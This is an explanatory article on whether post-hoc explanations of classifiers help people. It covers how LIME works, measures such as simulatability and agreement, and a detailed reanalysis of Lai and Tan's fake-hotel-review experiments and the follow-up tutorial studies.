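# Do post-hoc explanations help people make better predictions? Experiments on detecting deception and predicting model behaviour

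## What would it mean for an explanation to help?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction that a person or program produces after the prediction, without changing the model. It may be a set of highlighted words, a rule, a similar past case or a few sentences of reasons. Much of the interest in these explanations comes from the hope that they will help people better judge when to follow a model and when to overrule it. Experimenters have tested this hope with two tasks that are easy to confuse. In some studies people use a model's help to answer a question about the world, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and in others they predict what the model itself will do.

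The models are mostly classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories after a training algorithm has adjusted them on examples whose categories are known. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell real hotel reviews from invented ones with help from one of the simplest kinds, a linear support vector machine. It ignores word order, gives every word a fixed weight towards one category or the other, and adds up the weights. The sign of the total decides the label, which participants see as the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the outputs of small neural networks, and nobody can read a comparable list of word weights off a neural network.

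Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which explains a prediction after the fact and may give people useful information without revealing the mechanism. He noted that people also explain themselves post hoc, and that the process by which they make a decision may differ from the process by which they explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considered post-hoc explanations inadequate for medicine or criminal justice and urged developers to use models that people can understand directly. Part of the dispute is about faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. Faithfulness does not settle whether people benefit, because a reader might gain nothing from a faithful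 explanation and something from a rough one.

### The main kinds of explanation

In an invented example that applies to all of them, a hotel review contains the sentence "My stay was pure luxury", and a classifier labels the review deceptive.

- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. On screen this is usually highlighting, with "my" in a dark shade and "luxury" in a paler one. The colours need not show which way a word pushes; Lai and Tan left the direction out so as not to reveal the label.
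- A rule gives a condition under which the model almost always returns the same label, for instance "contains both 'my' and 'luxury'". Hase and Bansal tested a method called Anchor that searches for such rules.
- Similar examples are other cases for comparison. Lai and Tan showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data. A related design, the prototype model, classifies each input by its nearest stored case, so the example is part of the model and not strictly post hoc.
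- A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different label: take out "my", and the output becomes "genuine".
- Written reasons justify an answer in ordinary sentences. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used them for law-school admission questions, because highlighting cannot easily show that two statements contradict each other. When a language model writes the reasons for its own answer, the result is a self-explanation.

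### How LIME produces an attribution

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a feature-attribution method that works on any classifier, because it only submits inputs and reads the outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) based LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near a single input. LIME examines the model's behaviour near that input in four steps.

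1. It makes many altered copies of the input. In a text it deletes a random selection of words; in an image it greys out patches.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, say the probability of "deceptive".
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with most words gone.
4. It fits a linear model that uses only a few words to these weighted records. A procedure called the lasso, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, picks the words, and weighted least squares then sets their weights. Those weights are the explanation.

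In symbols, let *f* be the model, *x* the original input and *g* a simple substitute from some class *G*, here the linear models. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where the loss measures how far the substitute departs from the model on the altered copies *z*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

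Here *z'* is a string of ones and zeros that records which words a copy keeps, *D* is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly closeness decreases as that distance grows. The term Ω penalises complexity. For text, it is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* words, so an explanation can contain at most *K* words.

Suppose the lasso has kept "my" and "luxury" for the invented review. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the copies differ only in these two words. Let *D* be the number of deletions, and choose σ so that one deletion halves a copy's weight. Two deletions then cut it to a sixteenth, because the weight depends on the squared distance.

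| Copy of the review | Closeness weight | Model's probability of "deceptive" | LIME's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words kept | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| "luxury" deleted | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "my" deleted | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Both deleted | 0.0625 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The best-fitting line is 0.20 + 0.50 for "my" + 0.20 for "luxury". It fits the copy that lacks both words badly, but that copy has little influence on the fit. If all four copies had counted equally, the two word weights would have been 0.425 and 0.125, so the explanation depends partly on how we choose to define "near".

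Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. No straight line will be faithful to a model that bends sharply even close to the input, and the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". They also showed how LIME can help a developer, using a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME traced one of its predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion.

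### Judging the world and predicting the model

Suppose a real guest wrote the example review, and the classifier wrongly labelled it deceptive because of the words "my" and "luxury". A participant should answer "genuine" if she is asked whether the review is genuine, but "deceptive" if she is asked what the classifier will output, even though she sees the same review and highlights in both tasks. To judge the review well, she should remember that honest guests also write "my" and disregard the highlights, whereas to predict the classifier well she should treat the highlighted words as evidence of what it will output.

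Decision accuracy is how often a person's own answer matches the truth. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. (Lipton used the word more strictly, for a model so simple that a person could work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time.) The correct answers to the two tasks differ only when the model errs, so a person can score well on simulatability without understanding the model. Lai and Tan's classifier was right on 87% of its test reviews, so someone who knew the truth about every review and nothing about the classifier would have predicted its output 87% of the time. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions as test items, so that knowing the truth was no better than guessing at random.

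The idea of testing explanations by simulation goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers tended to recognise interpretability on sight instead of measuring it, and they described three kinds of measurement, from most to least expensive. The first has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The second gives lay people a simplified task, and the third replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the number of terms in a model. Simulation is a simplified task, and they described two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

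Later experimenters changed both the forward test and the counterfactual test. Taken literally, the forward test is often trivial because many explanations contain the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, includes a predicted probability, so a participant can read the label off it. With this kind of leakage, a high score doesn't show understanding. To prevent it, Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. For the counterfactual test, they edited the inputs themselves and asked participants for the model's new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent edits.

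That is now a common meaning of the term. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions, writes the test as a pair of predictions:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\mathrm{cf}}),\qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

The predictor *P* sees the original input *x*, the model's answer *y* and the altered input *x*<sub>cf</sub>, and predicts the model's answer to *x*<sub>cf</sub>, first without the explanation *e* and then with it. If the explanation helps *P* simulate the model, the second prediction should match the model's actual answer more often.

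A problem with the edited version is that the explanation may not cover the new text. Suppose the experimenter changes "my" to "our" in the hotel review. According to the LIME weights, removing "my" would lower the probability of "deceptive" to 0.40, making the label "genuine". But there is no weight for "our", because it was not in the original review, so the participant has to guess its effect. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) reports a similar problem with written explanations. When an explanation compared two animals' lifespans, some annotators thought it was enough to infer how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought it was not, because it mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore counted only new questions whose answer the explanation logically entails.

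Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how well results on simplified tasks carry over to real ones. Bansal and colleagues warned more directly that testing whether people can guess a model's prediction may be a misleading way to judge whether they will make better decisions. An experimenter who measures one of these outcomes therefore needs separate evidence before claiming the other.

### Compared with what?

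Lai and Tan's participants classified 72.5% of reviews correctly when they saw the predicted label together with a heatmap of the most heavily weighted words. This result can be compared in three ways, each leading to a different conclusion about whether the explanation helped.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Label plus heatmap (72.5%) is |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 51.1% | 21.4 points better |
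| People with the predicted label alone | 61.9% | 10.6 points better |
| The classifier alone | 87% | 14.5 points worse |

Against no help the result looks like a triumph, but that comparison credits the heatmap with everything the label did. Only the label-alone condition isolates what the explanation added. The classifier's own score bears on a different decision, whether to have a person in the loop at all when accuracy is the only concern. (Lai and Tan held that on ethical and legal grounds it often is not.)

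Bansal and colleagues repeatedly found the same pattern in studies that had reported gains from explanations. In one, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. Research on human-AI teams, with or without explanations, shows a similar split. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) named the two standards augmentation, where the team beats the person alone, and synergy, where it beats both the person and the AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of that meta-analysis, the average team performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the person or AI alone, whichever was better.

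In simulation tests, where people predict a model's output, the relevant baseline is how well they predict it without the explanation. Comparing them with the model alone is uninformative, since a model predicts its own output perfectly.

Experimenters can make these comparisons between or within subjects. In a between-subject design, each participant works under one condition and the experimenter compares groups, as in Lai and Tan's study. In a within-subject design, the same people work under several conditions and the experimenter compares each person's performance across them. Hase and Bansal, for example, had participants predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations.

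### Agreement, overreliance and complementary performance

Accuracy alone does not show how a person used the model. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the model's predicted label. Lai and Tan call this trust, though it measures behaviour rather than feeling. Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

A high agreement rate can be good or bad. Imagine 100 reviews, of which a classifier gets 80 right, and two participants who each agree with it 80 times. One agrees on exactly the 80 correct predictions and scores 100%. The other agrees on 60 of the correct ones and on all 20 mistakes, and scores 60%. In a task with two possible answers the relation is

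accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

where *p* is the model's accuracy, *a* the person's agreement rate when the model is right, and *b* her agreement rate when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation merely makes the model more persuasive and raises *a* and *b* by the same amount. Accuracy then changes by (2*p* − 1) times that amount. With a model that is right 87% of the time, ten extra points of agreement yield 7.4 extra points of accuracy, although the person has become no better at telling good predictions from bad. With a model that is right half the time the same persuasion yields nothing.

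Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers still measure overreliance in several ways. If a participant gives only a final answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether the participant adopted the model's mistake or would have made it unaided. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished.

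Complementary performance, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, is the strictest of these standards. It requires a person with a model to do better than either the person or the model alone. To beat the model, the person must correct its mistakes more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. A model that is 87% accurate makes only 13 mistakes in 100 cases, and if people also get most of those cases wrong on their own, an explanation may have almost no room to improve the result. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the model was about as accurate as their participants, so that each made errors the other might catch.

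## Did explanations help people spot fake hotel reviews?

Lai and Tan studied how much help people can take from a machine while still making the decision themselves. They arranged the options along a spectrum from full human agency, where a person reads the review and decides alone, to full automation, where the machine decides. In between, the person might see an explanation without the machine's answer, the answer alone, the answer with an explanation, or the answer with a statement of how often the machine is right.

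The researchers picked fake reviews because people are bad at spotting them and a simple classifier is good at it. Earlier studies had mostly tested explanations on tasks such as recognising objects or sorting texts by topic, where people already know the right answer and can use an explanation to find faults in the model. With fake reviews, the classifier has picked up patterns that people miss, so an explanation might instead help people learn some of them.

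### The reviews and the classifier

To mark participants' answers, an experimenter must know which reviews are fake, and can't reliably tell by reading them. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, solved this problem by commissioning fakes. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a dollar each to review one of the 20 most popular Chicago hotels on TripAdvisor. Each worker had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a flattering, realistic review that seemed to come from a customer. For the genuine reviews, Ott and colleagues started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They removed reviews that had fewer than five stars, were very short, were not in English, or were by first-time authors, who are more likely to be spammers.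 From the remaining 2,124, they chose 400 whose lengths matched those of the fakes.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added negative reviews gathered in a similar way. Lai and Tan used both collections, which together contain 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews.

Ott and colleagues first asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge which hotel reviews were fake, but some seemed to click at random to earn more per hour. Three student volunteers then judged 160 of the positive reviews and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Only the best of them clearly did better than chance. All three tended to call reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive, although half were. The volunteers also hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Linear classifiers that counted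 words and short phrases scored between 88% and 90% on the positive reviews.

Readers would not suspect the words that gave the fakes away. "Chicago", "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband" counted towards deceptive, while "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign counted towards genuine. Ott and colleagues argue that people who have never seen a hotel struggle to invent its spatial details, so they write about why they supposedly came and with whom. They were surprised that "my" and "I" counted towards deceptive, since earlier research had found that liars use such words less. They speculated that the paid writers were mentioning themselves more to sound credible.

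Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the 1,600 reviews and tested it on the other 320, of which it classified 87% correctly. Because the model is linear, they could take their explanations directly from its word weights, without an approximation such as LIME. So if the explanations didn't help people, it couldn't be because the weights shown differed from the model's.

### Nine kinds of help

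Lai and Tan assigned 80 Mechanical Turk workers to each of nine conditions.

- **No help.** The worker sees only the review.
- **Highlight.** The ten words with the largest weights appear in one colour.
- **Heatmap.** The same ten words appear in shades of blue, with the darkest for the heaviest.
- **Examples.** The worker also sees one similar genuine review and one similar deceptive review.
- **Label alone.** A line of text gives the machine's prediction.
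- **Label and stated accuracy.** The line adds that the machine is right about 87% of the time.
- **Label and examples.**
- **Label and heatmap.**
- **Label and random heatmap.** The shading falls on the same number of words, but a random draw decides which.

Lai and Tan picked the ten words by the size of their weights and hid the sign, which shows whether a word is evidence that the review is deceptive or genuine. If they had coloured the deceptive words red and the genuine ones green, a participant could have seen that a review was mostly red and read off the predicted label. Hiding the sign made the explanation much harder to use. A participant might see "my" and "location" in the same dark blue, although they are evidence for opposite answers, and would have to work out unaided which answer each word supported.

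The workers lived in the United States and had an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks. Each practised on three training reviews, with the same display as in the real task, and learned the correct answer after each guess. After an attention check, they judged 20 test reviews. Lai and Tan report in their appendix that workers earned a dollar plus two cents for every correct answer. A worker who always followed the label would have made about 15 cents more than one who guessed, which is a weak incentive to think hard. Nobody took part twice. In every condition, five workers judged each of the 320 reviews, for a total of 1,600 judgements per condition.

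### Accuracy under each condition

*Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the exact figures. The last three columns show how often participants chose the predicted label across all reviews, when the label was right, and when it was wrong.

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% | – | – | – |
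| Examples | 54.4% | – | – | – |
| Highlight | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Label alone | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and examples | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Without the label, explanations helped a little. The heatmap raised the no-help score by 6.5 points and the plain highlight raised it by 4.8, both statistically significant gains. The similar reviews raised it by 3.3 points, which just missed significance (*p* = 0.056, the probability of a difference at least that large if showing them had no effect). The difference between the heatmap and the plain highlight could easily be due to chance, although Lai and Tan had expected the heatmap to work better. The similar reviews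 were the slowest form of help, taking workers 14.4 minutes on average, against 8.3 minutes for the label and its accuracy.

Lai and Tan suspected that even the small gain from highlighting came largely from the practice round, and conceded that without it the highlights might not have helped at all. One of the three training reviews was a fake full of the word "my", which the display highlighted each time. One participant recalled that in the example "the review with the most 'My's' and 'I's' were deceptive" and had tried to match the pattern. That participant had learned, by luck, that one important word suggested a review was fake. Lai and Tan proposed tutorials to teach people what the highlighted words indicate, and later tested the idea on the same task.

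More generally, highlighted words are hard to use for this task. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) points out that fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect correlations in the training data rather than cues that readers connect with credibility. When a model labels a review negative and highlights "awful", readers can easily see why, but it is unclear what they should conclude from seeing "Chicago" in dark blue.

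Showing people the machine's predicted label made a larger difference, but they often rejected it. With the label alone, they chose the machine's answer only 64.4% of the time, and they overrode it in 35% of the cases where it was right. The machine was 87% accurate, while people without help were right about half the time. This may be partly because people don't know they are guessing. Lai and Tan note that most of their participants have read plenty of reviews online and may hold false beliefs about what a fake looks like. One man, who had managed hotels and read many guests' comment cards, estimated that he had judged between 11 and 15 of the 20 reviews correctly, but he got 10 right.

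### Random highlights and false claims about accuracy

Every addition to the label raised both agreement and accuracy, even random shading, which contained no information about the model. When Lai and Tan shaded words at random, agreement rose from 64.4% to 73.4%. With the real heatmap, it rose to 78.7%. Random shading therefore produced 9.0 of the heatmap's 14.3-point gain in agreement and 7.4 of its 10.6-point gain in accuracy. Without the random shading for comparison, readers would have credited the whole improvement to the word weights.

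Lai and Tan emphasized the remaining 5.3-point difference between the random and real heatmaps, which was significant, and concluded that people can extract something valuable from the weights beyond a placebo effect. But compared with the random heatmap, the real one raised agreement with the machine's label by 4.9 points when the label was right and by 8.2 points when it was wrong. Participants responded to the real weights, but there is no sign that the weights helped them notice the machine's mistakes.

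Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. In other conditions, Lai and Tan showed participants the same predictions with a claim that the machine was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. They left these conditions off their spectrum because the claims were untrue. Some participants also saw the claim as a frequency, so that an accuracy of 50% was followed by "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times".

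| Statement next to the label | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| 50%, with the frequency | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| 60%, with the frequency | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| 70% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 87% (true) | 74.6% | 79.6% |

In a task with two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time does no better than guessing. Participants who believed the 50% claim had no reason to follow the machine, yet the claim raised agreement by ten points over no accuracy statement. Cutting the claimed accuracy from 87% to 50% lowered agreement by only five points. People came closer to a sensible response when the claim was worded as a frequency. With "5 out of 10", agreement fell to 66.8%, which is not significantly different from agreement with the label alone.

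Those participants also did worse at the task. The claim was false and the machine was still right 87% of the time, so people who sensibly discounted its advice were discounting advice that was usually correct. In this experiment, anything that makes people follow the machine more often raises their score, whether or not it gives them a reason to.

### How much of the gain is agreement?

A calculation that Lai and Tan did not make, but that follows from their numbers, shows how far compliance alone would take a participant. Imagine someone who follows the label at rate *t* whether or not it is right. Her agreement rates with correct and incorrect labels are then both *t*, and the accuracy formula given earlier becomes:

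accuracy = 0.87 × *t* + 0.13 × (1 − *t*) = 0.13 + 0.74*t*

The agreement rate with the real heatmap was *t* = 0.787. At that rate, this blind follower gets 71.2% right, compared with 72.5% for the actual participants. Here is the same comparison for every condition with a label.

| Condition | Blind follower | Participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 60.7% | 61.9% | 1.2 |
| Label and random heatmap | 67.3% | 69.3% | 2.0 |
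| Label and examples | 68.4% | 69.7% | 1.3 |
| Label and heatmap | 71.2% | 72.5% | 1.3 |
| Label and stated accuracy | 71.9% | 74.6% | 2.7 |

The difference in the last column is what participants gained by being selective. It equals 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), where *p* is the model's accuracy and *a* and *b* are again the agreement rates with correct and incorrect labels. With *p* at 0.87, each point of gap between *a* and *b* adds 0.23 points of accuracy. The heatmap left this gap practically unchanged, at 5.3 points compared with 5.1 for the label alone. But it raised agreement by about 14 points on correct and incorrect labels alike, which accounts for the entire improvement in accuracy (0.74 × 14.3 = 10.6 points). Participants would have scored 87% if they had always followed the label.

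People may have agreed with the machine more often because they learned from the highlights, not because they followed it thoughtlessly. Someone who learned that "my" is a bad sign, and applied that to each review, would agree with the machine more often and share its mistakes, because she would be relying on the same words. People reached 57.6% accuracy with a heatmap and no label, which suggests that some of this learning happened. But random shading produced most of the extra agreement, and people can't learn anything about "my" from random shading. Under either explanation, participants matched the machine's answer more often but got no better at telling when it was wrong.

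Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed Lai and Tan's data together with nine other datasets. They compared giving people the machine's advice with a procedure in which a person and the machine answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the machine's answer breaks the tie. This procedure did better than giving advice in all ten datasets, which Berger and colleagues attribute mainly to people's inability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

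Hotel reviews were the only case where advice with an explanation sometimes did better than the tie-breaking procedure. It did so in three comparisons, because two people who are nearly guessing make poor tie-breakers. Even if coin flips replaced both people, though, the procedure would give the machine's answer three times in four and be right 68.5% of the time, close to the 69.7% scored by participants who saw the label and two similar reviews.

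### Are the differences statistically secure?

Each condition contains 1,600 judgements from only 80 people, who made 20 each. One worker's judgements are not independent of each other, since a worker who is inclined to trust machines will follow the label on most of them. Lai and Tan barred repeat participation to keep the conditions independent of one another, but this does not remove the dependence among one worker's answers.

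Their significance tests appear to ignore this dependence. If all 1,600 judgements are treated as independent, the difference of 4.8 points between highlighting and no help has a standard error of 1.76 points, which gives the published value of *p* = 0.006. The same calculation reproduces the published *p*-values for examples against no help and for heatmap against highlight.

How much this matters depends on how alike one worker's judgements are. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a condition's average grows by a factor of 1 + 19ρ. A correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the variance and raises the *p*-value for highlighting from 0.006 to about 0.05. Lai and Tan's claim that people read real information in the weights rests on the difference in agreement between the real and the random heatmap. That difference would still be significant at a correlation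 of 0.05, but not at 0.2, where *p* is about 0.11. Even at 0.2, the *p*-value for the difference between the label alone and the label with a heatmap would stay below 0.01. These correlations are illustrative, and finding the real ones would require an analysis by worker, but workers clearly did differ. With the label and heatmap, those who called the hints useful scored 77.6% and the others 68.9%.

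The figures for incorrect labels are even less certain. The machine got about 42 of the 320 test reviews wrong, so each percentage in that column is based on roughly 208 judgements of those reviews. The gap between agreement with correct and with incorrect labels therefore has a margin of error of at least six points. Lai and Tan found the gap significant in only two of the five conditions, the stated accuracy and, oddly, the random heatmap. The experiment could easily have missed a real change in selectivity, but it is very unlikely to have missed one big enough to explain the rise in accuracy, because widening the gap by ten points would add only 2.3 points to accuracy.

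### Performance and human agency

Lai and Tan saw a trade-off in their results, which they thought explanations could reduce. People's performance hardly improves until they see the machine's answer, but once they see it, they risk handing over the decision. People shown the label with a heatmap reached 72.5% accuracy, close to the 74.6% reached with the label and a statement that the machine was 87% accurate. Lai and Tan suggested that the heatmap might leave people with more agency, because a strong accuracy statement might pressure them into deferring.

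The agreement rates make this hard to accept. Participants followed the machine 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 79.6% of the time with the accuracy statement. If agency means overruling the machine when one sees fit, people exercised it about equally often in the two conditions. The accuracy statement seems to respect agency more if what matters is how people are influenced, at least when the statement is true. It gives them a relevant fact to weigh, whereas most of the heatmap's effect appeared even when the shading was random. People who saw the true accuracy also accepted fewer of the wrong labels, 69.8% against 74.1%, but there were so few wrong labels that the difference may be noise. Lai and Tan measured accuracy and agreement but did not measure agency separately, so their experiment cannot settle which sense of agency is right.

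Their conclusion still has some merit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of providing it on people's decisions. The real heatmap was valuable by that standard because people who saw it with the label made better decisions than people who saw the label alone, whether the improvement came from insight or persuasion. That may be enough for a traveller who only wants to avoid fake reviews.

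The result is less satisfying where an organisation keeps a person in charge to catch the machine's errors. Participants accepted 60.0% of the wrong labels when they saw the label alone and 74.1% when they also saw the heatmap. The heatmap made them more accurate overall, but it also went with more overreliance, a problem that recurs in other tasks. Lai and Tan warned that irrelevant details can raise people's trust in a machine, and urged caution in using such systems to support decisions.

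### Other reviews, other models

An improvement that comes from agreeing more is only as good as the model people agree with, and the 87% belongs to one particular collection of reviews. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020), in *Fake opinion detection*, compared commissioned fakes with fake book reviews that had appeared on Amazon and that press reports later exposed. They found that the two kinds differ substantially, and warned that classifiers trained on commissioned fakes may not work on real ones. They also cite a test from 2013 in which classifiers trained on Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews did little better than chance at picking out the reviews that the website Yelp had filtered as suspicious. (Yelp's filter is itself a secret algorithm, so nobody knows how many of those reviews were really fake.)

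Newer classifiers are not much more accurate on the original reviews. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) reports 90.5% accuracy for BERT, a neural language model, after further training on the task. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used BERT with LIME highlights in a later experiment with people on the same kind of reviews. Language models can now write fake reviews too. According to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor language models can distinguish model-written product reviews from real ones.

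A heatmap that worked as it did in 2019 would lose its benefit against fakes like those. Even if the model were right 70% of the time, a 14.3-point increase in people's agreement with it would raise their accuracy by only 5.7 points, compared with 10.6 in the experiment.

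## Can teaching or interaction make explanations more useful?

Lai and Tan suspected that people got little from highlighted words because nobody had taught them what the words indicate. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this on the same hotel reviews by giving people a short course before the task. They ran three preregistered experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers split evenly among six conditions. Each worker judged 20 reviews and earned $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer, which was more than workers earned in the 2019 study.

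### Why "Chicago" is a sign of deception

The classifier was again a linear support vector machine, with 86.3% accuracy, and it treated the word "Chicago" as evidence that a review is fake. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests tend to mention specific places. Readers have little reason to suspect the word, because all the hotels are in Chicago and a place name looks like a detail an honest guest would give.

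The cue also applies only to reviews of Chicago hotels. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific point of comparison from a well-travelled guest, and a classifier trained only on Chicago hotels would misread it. A person who has only memorised the word would repeat that mistake, but could correct it if they knew why the word matters.

Lai and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other tasks where outside events determine the right answer, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime on bail, because a model may find patterns that people have never noticed.

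Before the main experiments, 16 engineering graduate students worked through versions of the course in person and thought aloud. All eight who had read guidelines remembered some and applied them. Of the 12 who had studied example reviews, seven only memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. One student could not "find a rhyme or reason" for them. Some made up reasons to help them remember.

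### What a tutorial achieved on its own

The guidelines were six rules taken from earlier research on fake reviews, such as Ott and colleagues' finding that genuine reviews include more specific spatial details. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

The other tutorials used ten training reviews. Participants guessed whether each was fake, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words, in red if they were evidence of deception and in green if they were evidence of a genuine review. The researchers chose the ten reviews in three ways. One was at random. Another, SP-LIME, comes from the inventors of LIME and picks a set *S* whose highlights cover as many important words as possible:

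$$\max_{|S|\le 10}\;\sum_j I_j\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{word } j \text{ is highlighted somewhere in } S),\qquad I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

Here *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the importance of word *j* in review *i*. The third method, spaced repetition, counts a word only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, because students remember material better when they see it again after a gap.

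In the first experiment participants had no help during the test itself. Lai's thesis gives the exact figures.

| Tutorial | Accuracy without help | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Spaced repetition and guidelines | 59.2% | 90.0% |

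Every tutorial helped a little, but only the guidelines and the random examples did significantly better than no tutorial. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat guidelines and that carefully selected examples would beat random ones, but neither prediction held. The guidelines, a list that takes half a minute to read, did about as well as ten worked examples. Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them, since they rated the tutorial with the highest score least useful.

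The effect sizes in these experiments show that the researchers compared each person's total score, which avoids the dependence problem in the 2019 tests. They also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between one worker's answers. It is about 0.01 in the second experiment, where scores within each condition varied only slightly more than they would have if each worker's 20 answers had been independent. If the 2019 workers were similar, the published *p*-values for accuracy are more reliable than they seemed. Agreement with the machine may still vary more from worker to worker than accuracy does.

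### Coloured highlights

In the second experiment everyone took the combined tutorial, and the six groups then received different amounts of help during the test.

| Help during the test | Accuracy | Agreed when label was right | Agreed when label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
| Highlights in one colour | 57.8% | – | – |
| Red and green highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Red and green, with label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
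| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

The second row is the most direct test of Lai and Tan's suspicion. These participants read the rules and studied ten explained reviews, then saw the important words highlighted in shades of blue that didn't show whether each word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review. The tutorial did not teach them to read these highlights. They scored 57.8%, no better than trained people without highlights, and almost the same as people in 2019 who had a similar heatmap and only the short practice round.

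Using colours raised accuracy by 12.9 points over the blue highlights. Adding the predicted label to the colours raised it by only another 1.6 points, which was not significant. Lai and colleagues saw this as good for human agency, because people could perform well without seeing the machine's answer. But Lai and Tan had avoided such colours because they can reveal the label. If participants could infer the answer from the colours, showing the label would add little, and hiding it would not make them much more independent.

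Of the 320 participants who saw coloured highlights, 26 (8.1%) did better than the classifier on their own 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign for people and machines working together. Luck probably explains much of the result, since each participant judged only 20 reviews. A rough calculation from the agreement rates suggests that about 5% of participants would beat the classifier by chance even if they were all equally skilled.

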